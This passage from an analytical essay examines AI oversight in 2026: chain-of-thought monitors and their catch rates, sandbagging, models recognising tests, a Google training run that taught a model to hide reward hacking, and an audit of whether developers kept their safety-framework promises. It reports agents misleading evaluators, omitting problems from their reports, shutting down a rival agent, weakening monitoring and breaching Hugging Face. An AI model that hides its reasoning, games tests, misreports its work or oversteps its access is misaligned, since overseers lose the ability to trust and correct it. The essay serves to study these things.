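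A low score on such a test is hard to interpret. The model may lack the ability, or the testers may have failed to get its best performance, which Anthropic says happened in another of the Opus 4.6 tests. The model may also be sandbagging, which means doing badly on purpose. Mowshowitz points out that a model that wants to evade oversight has good reason to fail a test of whether it can. Judging whether a model could evade oversight therefore depends partly on judging whether it would, so the two reasons for confidence are less separate than they appear in the table.

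Soon afterwards METR, the nonprofit that later investigated the Hugging Face breach, assessed agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the risk of a rogue deployment, in which agents run without their developer's knowledge or permission. According to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), a machine-generated summary, METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but not to make it robust. Monitors caught more than 80% of attempts in artificial scenarios.

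A monitor that catches 80% of suspicious steps is decent protection against a long campaign but poor protection against one irreversible act. It misses a single step one time in five. If its misses are independent, the chance that it misses all five steps in a plan with five suspicious steps is 0.2^5, or about 1 in 3,000. The misses are unlikely to be independent, though, if the model can tell which steps the monitor handles badly.

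Google's October results for Gemini 4 Argon are less reassuring. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google writes that it can't rule out that the model is approaching Google's threshold for stealth and situational awareness. A model at that threshold could undermine or evade human oversight unless the developer added further protections. Mowshowitz adds that Argon's reasoning is readable by default, but that the model can often evade a monitor that reads its reasoning when it has an incentive to, though doing so makes it worse at hard tasks.

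A model working on a hard problem needs to write out its intermediate steps, so it can't easily keep a dangerous plan out of its written reasoning if the plan is itself hard. This is currently one of the better protections, but it gets weaker as models learn to do more without writing out their steps.

In a system card quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI also reported that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. That wording could describe a small change or a large one. Mowshowitz thinks that, for now, a monitor that sees both the model's reasoning and its actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

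Everyone in the dispute expects monitors to catch weaker models, so the trend across model generations matters more. These comparisons slightly favour Sutton's side, because a newer model was harder to monitor than the one before it. But there are only a few comparisons, and no developer has published catch rates for the same monitor and scenarios over several generations of models.

### What they did without being told to

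The results on the second question look better. Writing for Google, Dragan and Popa (2026) report in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to do so, although in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz considers even that falling behind, because he expects the tests to become more misleading and the challenge to grow over time.

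Anthropic saw worse behaviour when it put several Claude agents in one workspace, where they competed for resources and good scores. Claude Mythos 5 shut down a rival agent. The Japanese trade publication ITmedia reported this in *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*, along with cases where the model misled evaluators about the quality of its work. Anthropic designed these controlled experiments to bring out dangerous tendencies, so they show how the model can behave under pressure but give little evidence of how often it does so.

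The most common misbehaviour in ordinary work is less dramatic, with models leaving out problems when they report what they did. GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than its predecessor to omit known obstacles from its reports. The newsletter article *The Safety Tests Are Breaking* quotes a critic who found that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 "frequently seem pretty misaligned" in practice, much more so than he would have expected from their system cards. The models presented flawed work as finished, could identify the flaws when asked, and sometimes fooled AI reviewers.

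If an agent leaves its failures out of a report merely to look good, a test that looks for sabotage will miss the omission, because the agent has no hostile aim. But overseers depend on agents' reports to know what happened, so the effect on them is much the same as if the agent had planned to deceive them.

### Anthropic's case that the risk is low

A developer has to turn such results into an overall judgement. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's models contributing to a catastrophe through misaligned actions of their own. The analysis took six months and drew on information from hundreds of people. Sam Bowman of Anthropic described it in the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*.

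Researchers had expected to defend such a conclusion by arguing that the model is incapable of causing a catastrophe, that its aims are good, or that controls would stop it. Bowman found these arguments inadequate for today's models. Without monitoring, the models could already "do a lot of quite scary things", so it was no longer enough to argue that they were incapable.

By August 2026 Anthropic had raised its rating from very low to low. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers Mythos 5 and an unreleased model, and combines all three kinds of argument. Its main claims are roughly these:

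1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do serious harm without anybody noticing.
2. The misalignment that Anthropic knows about is unlikely to do much harm.
3. A severe misalignment that it doesn't know about, and that affects everything the model does, is very unlikely.
4. A severe misalignment that appears only in certain situations would do little harm on average.
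5. If a known misalignment or one of those situational ones did threaten a catastrophe, safeguards would be likely to prevent it.
6. If the model were misaligned through and through, safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

The last claim matters most for control because it means Anthropic has least confidence in its safeguards in the case control is supposed to cover, a model that consistently works against its developer. The overall rating therefore depends heavily on the claims that such a model is very unlikely to exist and that it wouldn't be good enough at hiding.

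Anthropic supports its claim that hidden misalignment is "very unlikely" with four arguments for weaker conclusions. Evidence from earlier models and the alignment assessment each suggest that it is unlikely. Training processes designed to be adversarial and a review of how the company trained these particular models each suggest that it is somewhat unlikely. Together, the four can make a strong argument, but only if they could fail independently. If each cut the odds of hidden misalignment by a factor of 3, all four would cut them by a factor of 81. If two relied on tests that the model had recognised as tests, those two would fail together, and the other two would cut the odds by a factor of 9.

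### METR's review

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict on this case in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

They agreed that the risk was low but were much more critical of the argument for that conclusion. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

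The reviewers also read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples that the company had withheld from the public one. Those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Withholding the examples may have been reasonable, since a published list of a monitor's failures could help somebody evade it. But nearly everyone else who judges Anthropic's monitoring has only the public evidence. They should therefore trust the monitoring somewhat less than that evidence alone would warrant, though they can't tell how much less.

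Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from the internal report, so they could find weak reasoning in it but not problems that Anthropic had missed. Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed the review but did neither, and METR made only small changes after the company's feedback, none of which altered a conclusion. Anthropic deserves some credit for allowing a review this critical, but a company veto is generally a poor basis for outside scrutiny, because nobody hears about the reviews that a company stops.

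Some of Anthropic's own disclosures are consistent with METR's doubts about monitoring. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists, among the events in the August report, an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. However well a monitor performs in tests, it can't catch agents it doesn't cover. OpenAI also found this when its agents attacked Hugging Face while no reasoning monitor was running.

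### Why that reason expires

The chance of a model doing serious harm behind its developer's back is, roughly,

P(it tries) × P(it succeeds without getting caught, if it tries)

Suppose each probability is 1%, so their product is 1 in 10,000. Now suppose the next model's aims are no worse, but it is capable enough to raise the second probability to 50%. The product rises 50-fold to 1 in 200, even though every test of the model's behaviour gives the same result as before. If a risk is low because of a model's limited ability, ordinary progress is enough to raise it.

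A developer can improve alignment training and safeguards from one model to the next, unlike the protection that comes from a model's limited ability. If they improve fast enough, they can replace that protection as it weakens. METR's view that they were not the main reason for low risk in July means that they had not yet replaced it at Anthropic.

The time available for this is probably getting shorter. In November METR reviewed another part of the same document, this time with far more access to non-public data. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI systems speeding up AI research. Faster research would bring the next jump in ability sooner.

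METR estimated that AI was speeding up research and development at Anthropic about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. If the argument that a model lacks the ability to evade oversight would have held for a year at the old pace, it would hold for a little over six months at 1.9 times that pace and four months at 3 times. This assumes that the abilities needed to evade oversight improve in step with research generally, which nobody has shown.

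Anthropic still rated the misalignment risk as low for Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, and Mowshowitz tentatively agreed. He was less happy with the company's method for reaching such ratings, which he described as gathering a lot of data and then going by feel. Anthropic admitted in its August report that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. A rating by feel is most likely to be wrong after a sudden change, because the people making it are used to each model being only slightly better than the last.

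### How reading a model's reasoning works

Much of the remaining confidence in oversight comes from chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a monitor model reads an agent's reasoning. The monitor is usually also given the commands the agent runs, and scores how suspicious the reasoning and commands look together. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system alerts a person or blocks the action. Google has a dedicated team to respond to such alerts and calls this kind of monitoring one of its most effective techniques.

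Monitoring a model's written reasoning works because the model usually has little incentive to hide it. An agent that is about to cheat on a software test will often write that it is going to cheat. Its commands alone might look like ordinary programming, so the written intention makes the cheating much easier to recognize.

Anthropic used the same idea to look for sandbagging in Opus 4.6. It took a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from tests of dangerous abilities and had a model read them for signs of deliberate underperformance. Anthropic assumed only that Opus 4.6 was unlikely to sandbag without ever mentioning it. For example, if it had underperformed on purpose in 100 of the transcripts and had a 5% chance of mentioning it in each, the chance of no mention in any of them would be 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. But that chance would be 100% if the model had learned never to mention it.

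### Google's training accident

Training can push a model in that direction without anyone intending it. Google penalised a model for reward hacking, which means taking shortcuts such as making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. It accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and did not contribute to any product. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's safety report.

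During training, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions that tend to indicate a shortcut became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who tracked only the cheating-related words would have wrongly concluded that the penalty was working.

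The table combines the last two figures to show the change. It assumes that the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, as their telltale features did.

| | Start of training | End of training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shortcuts taken (start = 100) | 100 | 126 |
| Of these, taken silently | 11 | 46 |
| Of these, mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |

The number of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them roughly quadrupled, while the number it mentioned fell by only about a tenth. Its use of words about cheating fell much more, which suggests that it also became less explicit about the shortcuts it still mentioned, although the two measures may count different things.

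The penalty was probably the cause. In a similar Google run, the model's reasoning was hidden from the grading process, and its talk of shortcuts stayed about the same throughout. This compares only one run of each kind, but the penalty is also the obvious explanation. The model could avoid it just as well by not mentioning a shortcut as by not taking one, and not mentioning it was presumably easier to learn.

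At the end, the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts, so a monitor would soon have caught a model that cheated often. If each shortcut independently has a 36.4% chance of going unmentioned, the chance that ten in a row go unmentioned is about 1 in 24,000. But the chance that the model would leave any single shortcut unmentioned had risen from 11% to 36%. The loss is worst for rare, serious actions, which developers most want a monitor to catch.

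The accident also shows why developers can't simply train away whatever their monitors find. Dragan and Popa give it as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Google instead uses alerts to find and fix flaws in its training environments, so that the shortcut stops earning a reward. This is slower, and it requires a developer to leave bad reasoning unpenalised so that similar reasoning stays visible.

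Anthropic disclosed in its August report that it, like Google, had exposed its models' reasoning to grading pressure, "quite a lot" in Mowshowitz's words. *The Safety Tests Are Breaking* reports that accidents of this kind affected three successive Anthropic models. After each accident, the developer cannot be sure whether a model whose reasoning looks harmless has harmless intentions or has only learned to write that way.

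An AISI report in May 2026 examined whether oversight will get harder, and developers have since given some reasons to think that it will, even without accidents. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less revealing than that of earlier models, and GPT-6.2 Astra's was less revealing still. Models also differ in how well they can control what they write in their reasoning when asked to. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro was still better at this than any newer model, and that nobody knew of its ability until months after release because the benchmark for measuring it did not exist yet.

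This is a problem for optimists who think present methods can keep pace. Leike's "easy mode" lasts only as long as researchers can read what models produce. Models' reasoning is still mostly readable, so he isn't wrong yet. But that readability is partly a side effect of how developers train their models, and they can lose it by accident.

### Models that recognise tests

Every test of what a model does unprompted assumes that it would do the same in real use, but a model that recognises a test may behave well only because it is being tested. Google and OpenAI both report that their models increasingly recognise tests. Mowshowitz describes this recognition as much higher in Argon than in earlier Gemini models. OpenAI saw more signs of it in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, which Mowshowitz says was already highly aware of tests and sometimes recognised them without saying so.

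Suppose that testers run 300 scenarios and see no sabotage. By the same calculation as for jailbreaks, they can be 95% confident that the model would commit sabotage in fewer than 3/300, or 1%, of such situations. But if the model recognised 270 of the scenarios as tests and would have behaved well in those regardless, only the other 30 are informative, and the bound rises to about 3/30, or 10%. The testers could exclude the recognised scenarios and report the 10% bound if the model wrote down each time that it suspected a test, but if it didn't, they would still believe that the bound was 1%.

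Argon considered hijacking a compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run, but decided not to because "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". This would be scored as a pass, but Argon's stated reason would no longer apply if it thought nobody was watching.

However, models don't always behave better when they recognize that they are being tested. Google's researchers found that earlier Gemini models sometimes misbehaved because they thought a scenario was a puzzle that called for unconventional methods, or a simulation in which nothing mattered. A test can therefore overstate the danger as well as understate it. The same kind of belief can also cause harm outside the laboratory. It led Mythos 5 to publish malicious software on a real site.

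More realistic tests would help, but a capable model may notice smaller and smaller clues that it is being tested. Developers can also look at real use, where recognising a test is hardly an issue, but the evidence there is less clear. A week after Google reported that Argon had not sabotaged monitoring in its tests, OpenAI described the two agents that had weakened its monitoring during real work. They were another company's models, so this doesn't contradict Google's result. But those agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken monitoring, and a test meant to tempt a model to rebel might never have included such routine instructions.

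## Checking whether developers kept their own safety policies

OpenAI was not running its reasoning monitors during the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach, and Anthropic had not yet applied its blocking classifiers to hacking when spies misused Claude Code. A safeguard has no effect if the developer doesn't use it, so the record has to cover what developers do as well as what their methods can do.

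Sutton's argument is also easiest to test today by looking at developers' conduct, since it implies that they will drop burdensome promises when rivals are close behind. Developers put these promises in writing in their safety frameworks, so he and the optimists can check whether they keep them.

### From a threshold to a safeguard

Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones within months. In outline, the early versions of Anthropic's policy worked like this:

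1. The company describes a dangerous ability, such as being able to help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon.
2. Staff test new models for that ability.
3. Executives decide whether a model has reached the threshold. Under the rules that Anthropic describes in Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, a model also counted if the company had not yet shown that it was far enough below.
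4. If the model counts, the company must protect it against misuse by customers and against theft of its weights.
5. If the protections aren't ready, the company holds the model back and, if necessary, stops training stronger ones.

The third step causes the most trouble. Anthropic (2026) wrote that thresholds had turned out far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high. Laboratory trials would provide better evidence, but they take so long that stronger models are released before the results are ready.

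The people who make the decision also work for the company. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" make the final judgement. At OpenAI, leaders can override the internal Safety Advisory Group. It is unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release that its executives wanted.

### How to audit a promise

An outsider can check a promise in four steps:

1. Quote the commitment as it stood on the day, not as it stands now. Anthropic published eight versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2026, four of them in the last three months of that period.
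2. Find the event that triggered it, such as a test result, a product launch or a date.
3. Record what the developer did and when, from dated documents where possible.
4. Give the promise one of five scores.

The scores are:

- Kept: the developer did what it had promised by the time it was due.
- Kept late: the developer did it, but after that time.
- Changed before it fell due: the developer weakened or removed the promise before the trigger arrived.
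- Broken: the trigger arrived while the promise stood, and the developer didn't act.
- Impossible to check: outsiders can't tell whether the trigger arrived or what the developer did.

The third score is the contentious one. Suppose a restaurant promises to close for cleaning if it ever finds a mouse, then withdraws the promise after the cook hears scratching in the wall. The restaurant has not broken its promise, but few customers would give it credit for that.

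A small case illustrates the procedure. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its safety policy and reported several lapses. It had promised to test its models every three months, but finished the latest round three days late. Some of the tests also lacked basic techniques for getting a model's best performance. In the revision log on its website, Anthropic (2026) gives better tests as the reason for the delay and says it extended the interval to six months in response. The score for this commitment is "kept late". The delay did no harm, and Anthropic deserves credit for reporting it, but reporting a trivial lapse is little evidence that a company would report a serious one.

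### Anthropic's protections for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 without knowing whether the model needed stronger protections. Its policy required them in cases of such uncertainty, and the classifiers were in place on launch day. The company had started preparing them when its latest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, still did not need them. Anthropic therefore kept this promise, regardless of how well the classifiers worked.

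It is also the best evidence that a framework can change what a company does. Anthropic writes that it developed its classifiers to comply with the policy. Some other companies then introduced similar classifiers.

However, Anthropic narrowed its promise to protect the weights on 14 May, eight days before it activated the protections. The promise had excluded insiders, meaning people with legitimate access to Anthropic's systems, only if they were highly sophisticated and working under the influence of a state. Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders, so it no longer promised that its security would stop a skilled employee from stealing the model on their own initiative.

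Anthropic calls this a minor revision. The change is partly defensible, since hardly any company can stop a determined expert on its own staff, and an accurate promise is better than an impressive one the company can't keep. But Anthropic had little reason to change the wording that week unless it couldn't meet it, in which case the old policy would have required it to hold Opus 4 back. This half scores "changed before it fell due".

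### The pause that never came due

Anthropic's most demanding promise was to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" whenever its scaling outpaced its safety procedures, according to the original wording quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The promise made no exception for competition. The 2024 version of the policy kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

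On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced that policy with a new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it can't commit to the industry-wide measures unilaterally. One of them is that, once AI can dramatically speed up AI research, every developer should be able to make a strong argument that even its own chief executive couldn't misuse the models to cause a catastrophe. At that point, Anthropic itself plans to monitor all its critical development work, run ambitious security projects and publish the results.

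What remains of the promise to delay depends on competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | Match their safety, and delay if necessary |
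| A competitor introduces a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

These promises do not cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is when people would most want somebody to slow down. In April Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, but it would have had that freedom without a policy.

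Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. If one careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the developer that paused can no longer do research on the strongest models or influence anyone. The world could then be more dangerous than if nobody had paused. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

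Anthropic gives other reasons too. Because thresholds are ambiguous, crossing one doesn't persuade governments to act, and the US government had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the protections the strongest models would need may be more than any single company can provide. The research organisation RAND says its highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but says it chose to be open about the problem instead.

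The critics object to different things. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute thinks little of value was lost. In the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she says the policy had always focused on future catastrophes at the expense of present harms, and that the company was now dropping a "veneer of safety". Other critics valued the promise and wanted it restored.

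I don't dismiss the collective action argument, but it would justify continuing at any level of danger as long as one rival was less careful. Anthropic also had competitors in 2023, and its promise to pause was valuable because it didn't depend on what they did. The difference by 2026 was that the demanding thresholds had come into view and governments were not coordinating safeguards, which Anthropic had expected them to be doing by then.

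The promise was also closer to falling due than its score suggests. On 10 February, two weeks before the change, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the company's first threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out was getting harder and relied on more subjective judgement than it would like. Crossing that threshold would have required a written case that the risks from misalignment were under control, but would not by itself have forced a pause. Anthropic was already writing such reports voluntarily. The company says the situation in which it would have had to stop had "not yet arisen", though it looked likely enough to prepare for. The promise is therefore scored "changed before it fell due", and Anthropic says it made the change partly because the promise might fall due.

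The replacement promises are mostly impossible to check. Only Anthropic knows whether it believes it has a significant lead, and what counts as a highly capable model is open to interpretation. The February policy defined this as a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the rate of AI progress or doubling researchers' productivity, which is easier. In April, Anthropic confirmed that it meant the rate of progress. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic was 1.9 times by November, so the choice of definition could determine whether the company has reached its own threshold.

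### OpenAI's pause over Astra

OpenAI's equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, has a High and a Critical threshold for hacking. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the framework required OpenAI to slow development of a Critical model until it had the right safeguards.

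The trigger came in August 2026, a few weeks after the Hugging Face breach, in which Astra had played no part.

| Date (2026) | What OpenAI did |
| --- | --- |
| After the breach in July | Stopped research runs that could execute code or reach the internet, and let them resume case by case. Paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules |
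| 18 August | Still had its largest planned training run on hold, and announced that it would revise the framework |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run under new safety and security requirements |
| 1 September | Declared Astra the first Critical model, and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |

OpenAI then released the model as GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the company had planned to give the most advanced hacking abilities only to a small group of testers at first, and had warned customers that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

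This promise scores "kept". OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring uses computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use, and describes great cost and delays to its research. Axios thought this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing work on one of its own models because of hacking risks. The slowdown counts against Sutton's premise, since OpenAI's competitors didn't slow down.

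The two-week pause is weak evidence that OpenAI followed its safety framework. OpenAI's agents had just broken into another company, so it had strong reasons to be careful whatever the framework required. The pause was a response to that breach, not to the threshold. A better test would be a developer that crosses a threshold when a rival is about to launch and no recent incident gives it another reason for caution.

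OpenAI also decided for itself when the trigger had been met. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reported in July that safety experts already took the Hugging Face breach as a sign of Critical ability. The agents had found unknown weaknesses and attacked a real company without anyone asking them to, which is at least close to the second definition. But the breach took some 700 agents working together, and it is debatable whether Hugging Face was a well-defended target. If the breach was the trigger, OpenAI recognised it about 17 days after connecting its agents with the breach. Any delay probably made little practical difference, because OpenAI had already paused much of the relevant work for other reasons.

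OpenAI decided that the safeguards were good enough 25 days after the first announcement. As part of its evidence, it built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that led to the breach, and added tempting opportunities to attack the surrounding systems. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to take these opportunities in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI does not give the number of runs. According to News Anyway's summary of the model's system card, Astra can deliberately underperform in tests without getting caught and can sometimes evade monitors when asked to commit sabotage. These findings are compatible because the test measured what Astra tends to do, not what it could do. Together, they mean that the decision to release Astra relied a good deal on its good behaviour.

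Eleven days after OpenAI announced that Astra might be Critical, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company planned to revise the framework. OpenAI wants the framework to cover training as well as release. That change is sensible after a breach inside its own laboratory, and it could make the policy stricter. But a company has an incentive to weaken a rule that is costing it money, so an auditor should compare the old and new versions clause by clause.

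### Google's late report and xAI's late framework

Two cases from 2025 concern documentation, which is easier to deliver than a pause. In 2023, Google and other developers promised the White House that they would publish reports on their significant new models. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and published its first safety documentation about three weeks later. That document was short, and later reports gave fuller results.

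Google explained that the first release was experimental, that it had tested the model beforehand, and that it would publish the documentation when the model became generally available. Critics replied that the public could already use the model. Their argument is stronger, because an unreported danger is the same whether or not the product is labelled "experimental". The promise had no deadline, so a lenient auditor could score it "kept", but "kept late" seems fairer because a safety report is most useful before people start relying on the model.

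xAI was one of the companies that promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. It produced a draft in time and promised a finished version within three months. That deadline passed in May without an announcement, and xAI published the finished framework in August, after it had launched Grok 4. This too scores "kept late".

Checking whether a developer published its safety framework by the deadline doesn't show whether the framework has much effect. A panel that graded developers in 2026 found no procedure at xAI that connected crossing a threshold with a decision about release, which made the thresholds "effectively non-binding".

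### How the tally changes

| Promise | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic: test models every three months (2024) | Kept late |
| Anthropic: stronger protection against misuse of Opus 4 (2025) | Kept |
| Anthropic: security against insiders for the same model (2025) | Changed before it fell due |
| Google: safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | Kept late |
| xAI: finished framework within three months (2025) | Kept late |
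| Anthropic: pause if safeguards fall behind (2026) | Changed before it fell due |
| Anthropic: delay while it has a significant lead (2026) | Impossible to check |
| OpenAI: stronger safeguards for a Critical model (2026) | Kept |

None of the seven promises that outsiders can check is scored "broken", so an industry spokesperson could truthfully claim that developers broke none of them. If changing a promise before it fell due counts as a failure, developers failed on two of the seven, or 29%. If lateness also counts, they failed on five, or 71%. The result depends heavily on the counting rule, and none of these figures is a failure rate for the industry, because the sample was only eight promises, chosen because people argued about them.

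A policy change shouldn't always count as a failure. A developer that could never revise its policy would still be using tests designed for the chatbots of 2023. It makes sense to ask whether the change weakened a promise, and whether the developer made it because the promise was about to become burdensome. By Anthropic's own account, the answer to both questions is yes for its February revision. The footnote about insiders clearly weakened a promise, and its timing suggests that the promise was about to become burdensome.

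Frequent revision also makes any single promise less reliable, even when most revisions are harmless. Anthropic revised its policy seven times in 32 months. If each revision had a one-in-ten chance of removing a particular promise, the promise would have about a 48% chance (0.9^7) of surviving all seven. Anyone relying on a promise about a model three years away should probably assume its chance of surviving is no higher than that.

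How much the promises demanded of developers matters more than how many there were. The three that developers kept late required only tests or documents. Among the more demanding promises, OpenAI kept its promise on Astra, which clearly supports the optimists' premise. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, which clearly supports Sutton's premise, and its reason for withdrawing comes close to restating that premise.

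### What the outside graders found

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades developers twice a year. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, the institute collected evidence from public documents and a survey of the companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded each area from A+ to F, and the institute averaged their grades.

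| Company | Overall grade (score) | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Answered the survey |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B− | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | D | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C− | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | D− | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | D− | F | No |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F | No |
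| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | No |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | No |

The industry as a whole did worst on "existential safety", which covers a company's plans for keeping control of much more capable systems. The panel called existing efforts "entirely inadequate". It also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own, and complained of a "moving goalpost". Anthropic's case is the best documented of the four. The institute's first recommendation to Anthropic was to reverse the February change.

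Anthropic has the best grade for its framework in the index but also made both of the changes in the audit's tally. Both results are possible because the index grade depends mostly on how detailed a policy is, while the audit can only count against a company that has promised something specific. Mistral and DeepSeek have published no framework, so there are no promises to check them against. Ranking developers only by broken or weakened promises would therefore favour those that promise nothing, just as counting disclosed incidents favours those that disclose nothing.

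The grades also have weaknesses. The experts chose their own weights and the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so nobody outside can see how much they disagreed. Companies that didn't answer the survey had fewer chances to show what they do in private. Mistral, which came last, told AFP that the method doesn't suit its approach of releasing open models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The evidence stops on 3 June 2026, so OpenAI's grade doesn't account for its worst conduct of the year, the Hugging Face breach, or its best, the pause, which both came later.

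### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement concluding that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". The nonprofit's announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), accuses the company of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. According to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*, the organisers also object to the February change and allege that Anthropic tried to weaken AI bills in California and New York while publicly supporting stronger oversight.

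The unusual mix of signatories includes the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and the Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) also lists Beff Jezos, the pseudonym of a prominent campaigner for faster AI development. People who want AI development to go faster can sign a complaint about hypocrisy alongside people who want it to slow down, so the list is better evidence of how many people distrust Anthropic's image than of what they want the company to do.

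Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) points out that the statement concerns the company's conduct and is not a technical test of its models. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, argues that a company can't convincingly present itself as safe while weakening its earlier commitments. The facts of the February change support him. But "not safe" is a judgement against an absolute standard, and no other large developer gets a better grade from the institute.

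Anthropic had defended itself against similar charges in September, after a researcher resigned and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reported that the company pointed to its tests for dangerous abilities and its scaling policy, and claimed "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also published an essay calling for an industry-wide slowdown.

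The day after the statement came out, Amodei in effect answered it. At the opening of trading, he promised that Anthropic would pace the training and deployment of its systems, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that they are safe and will stay under human control. He told CNBC that the company could drive at 200 miles an hour but might choose 90 while it worked out how to do so safely. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) reports both remarks and notes that shareholders now press the company for profit.

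Taken literally, this pledge is stronger than the written policy because it makes no exception for competitors, and it would restore much of what Anthropic removed in February. But it sets no threshold or date, and Anthropic itself decides when it is confident enough, so for now the pledge belongs under "impossible to check". Anthropic could make it checkable by writing it into the policy.

### Deadlines for outside auditors

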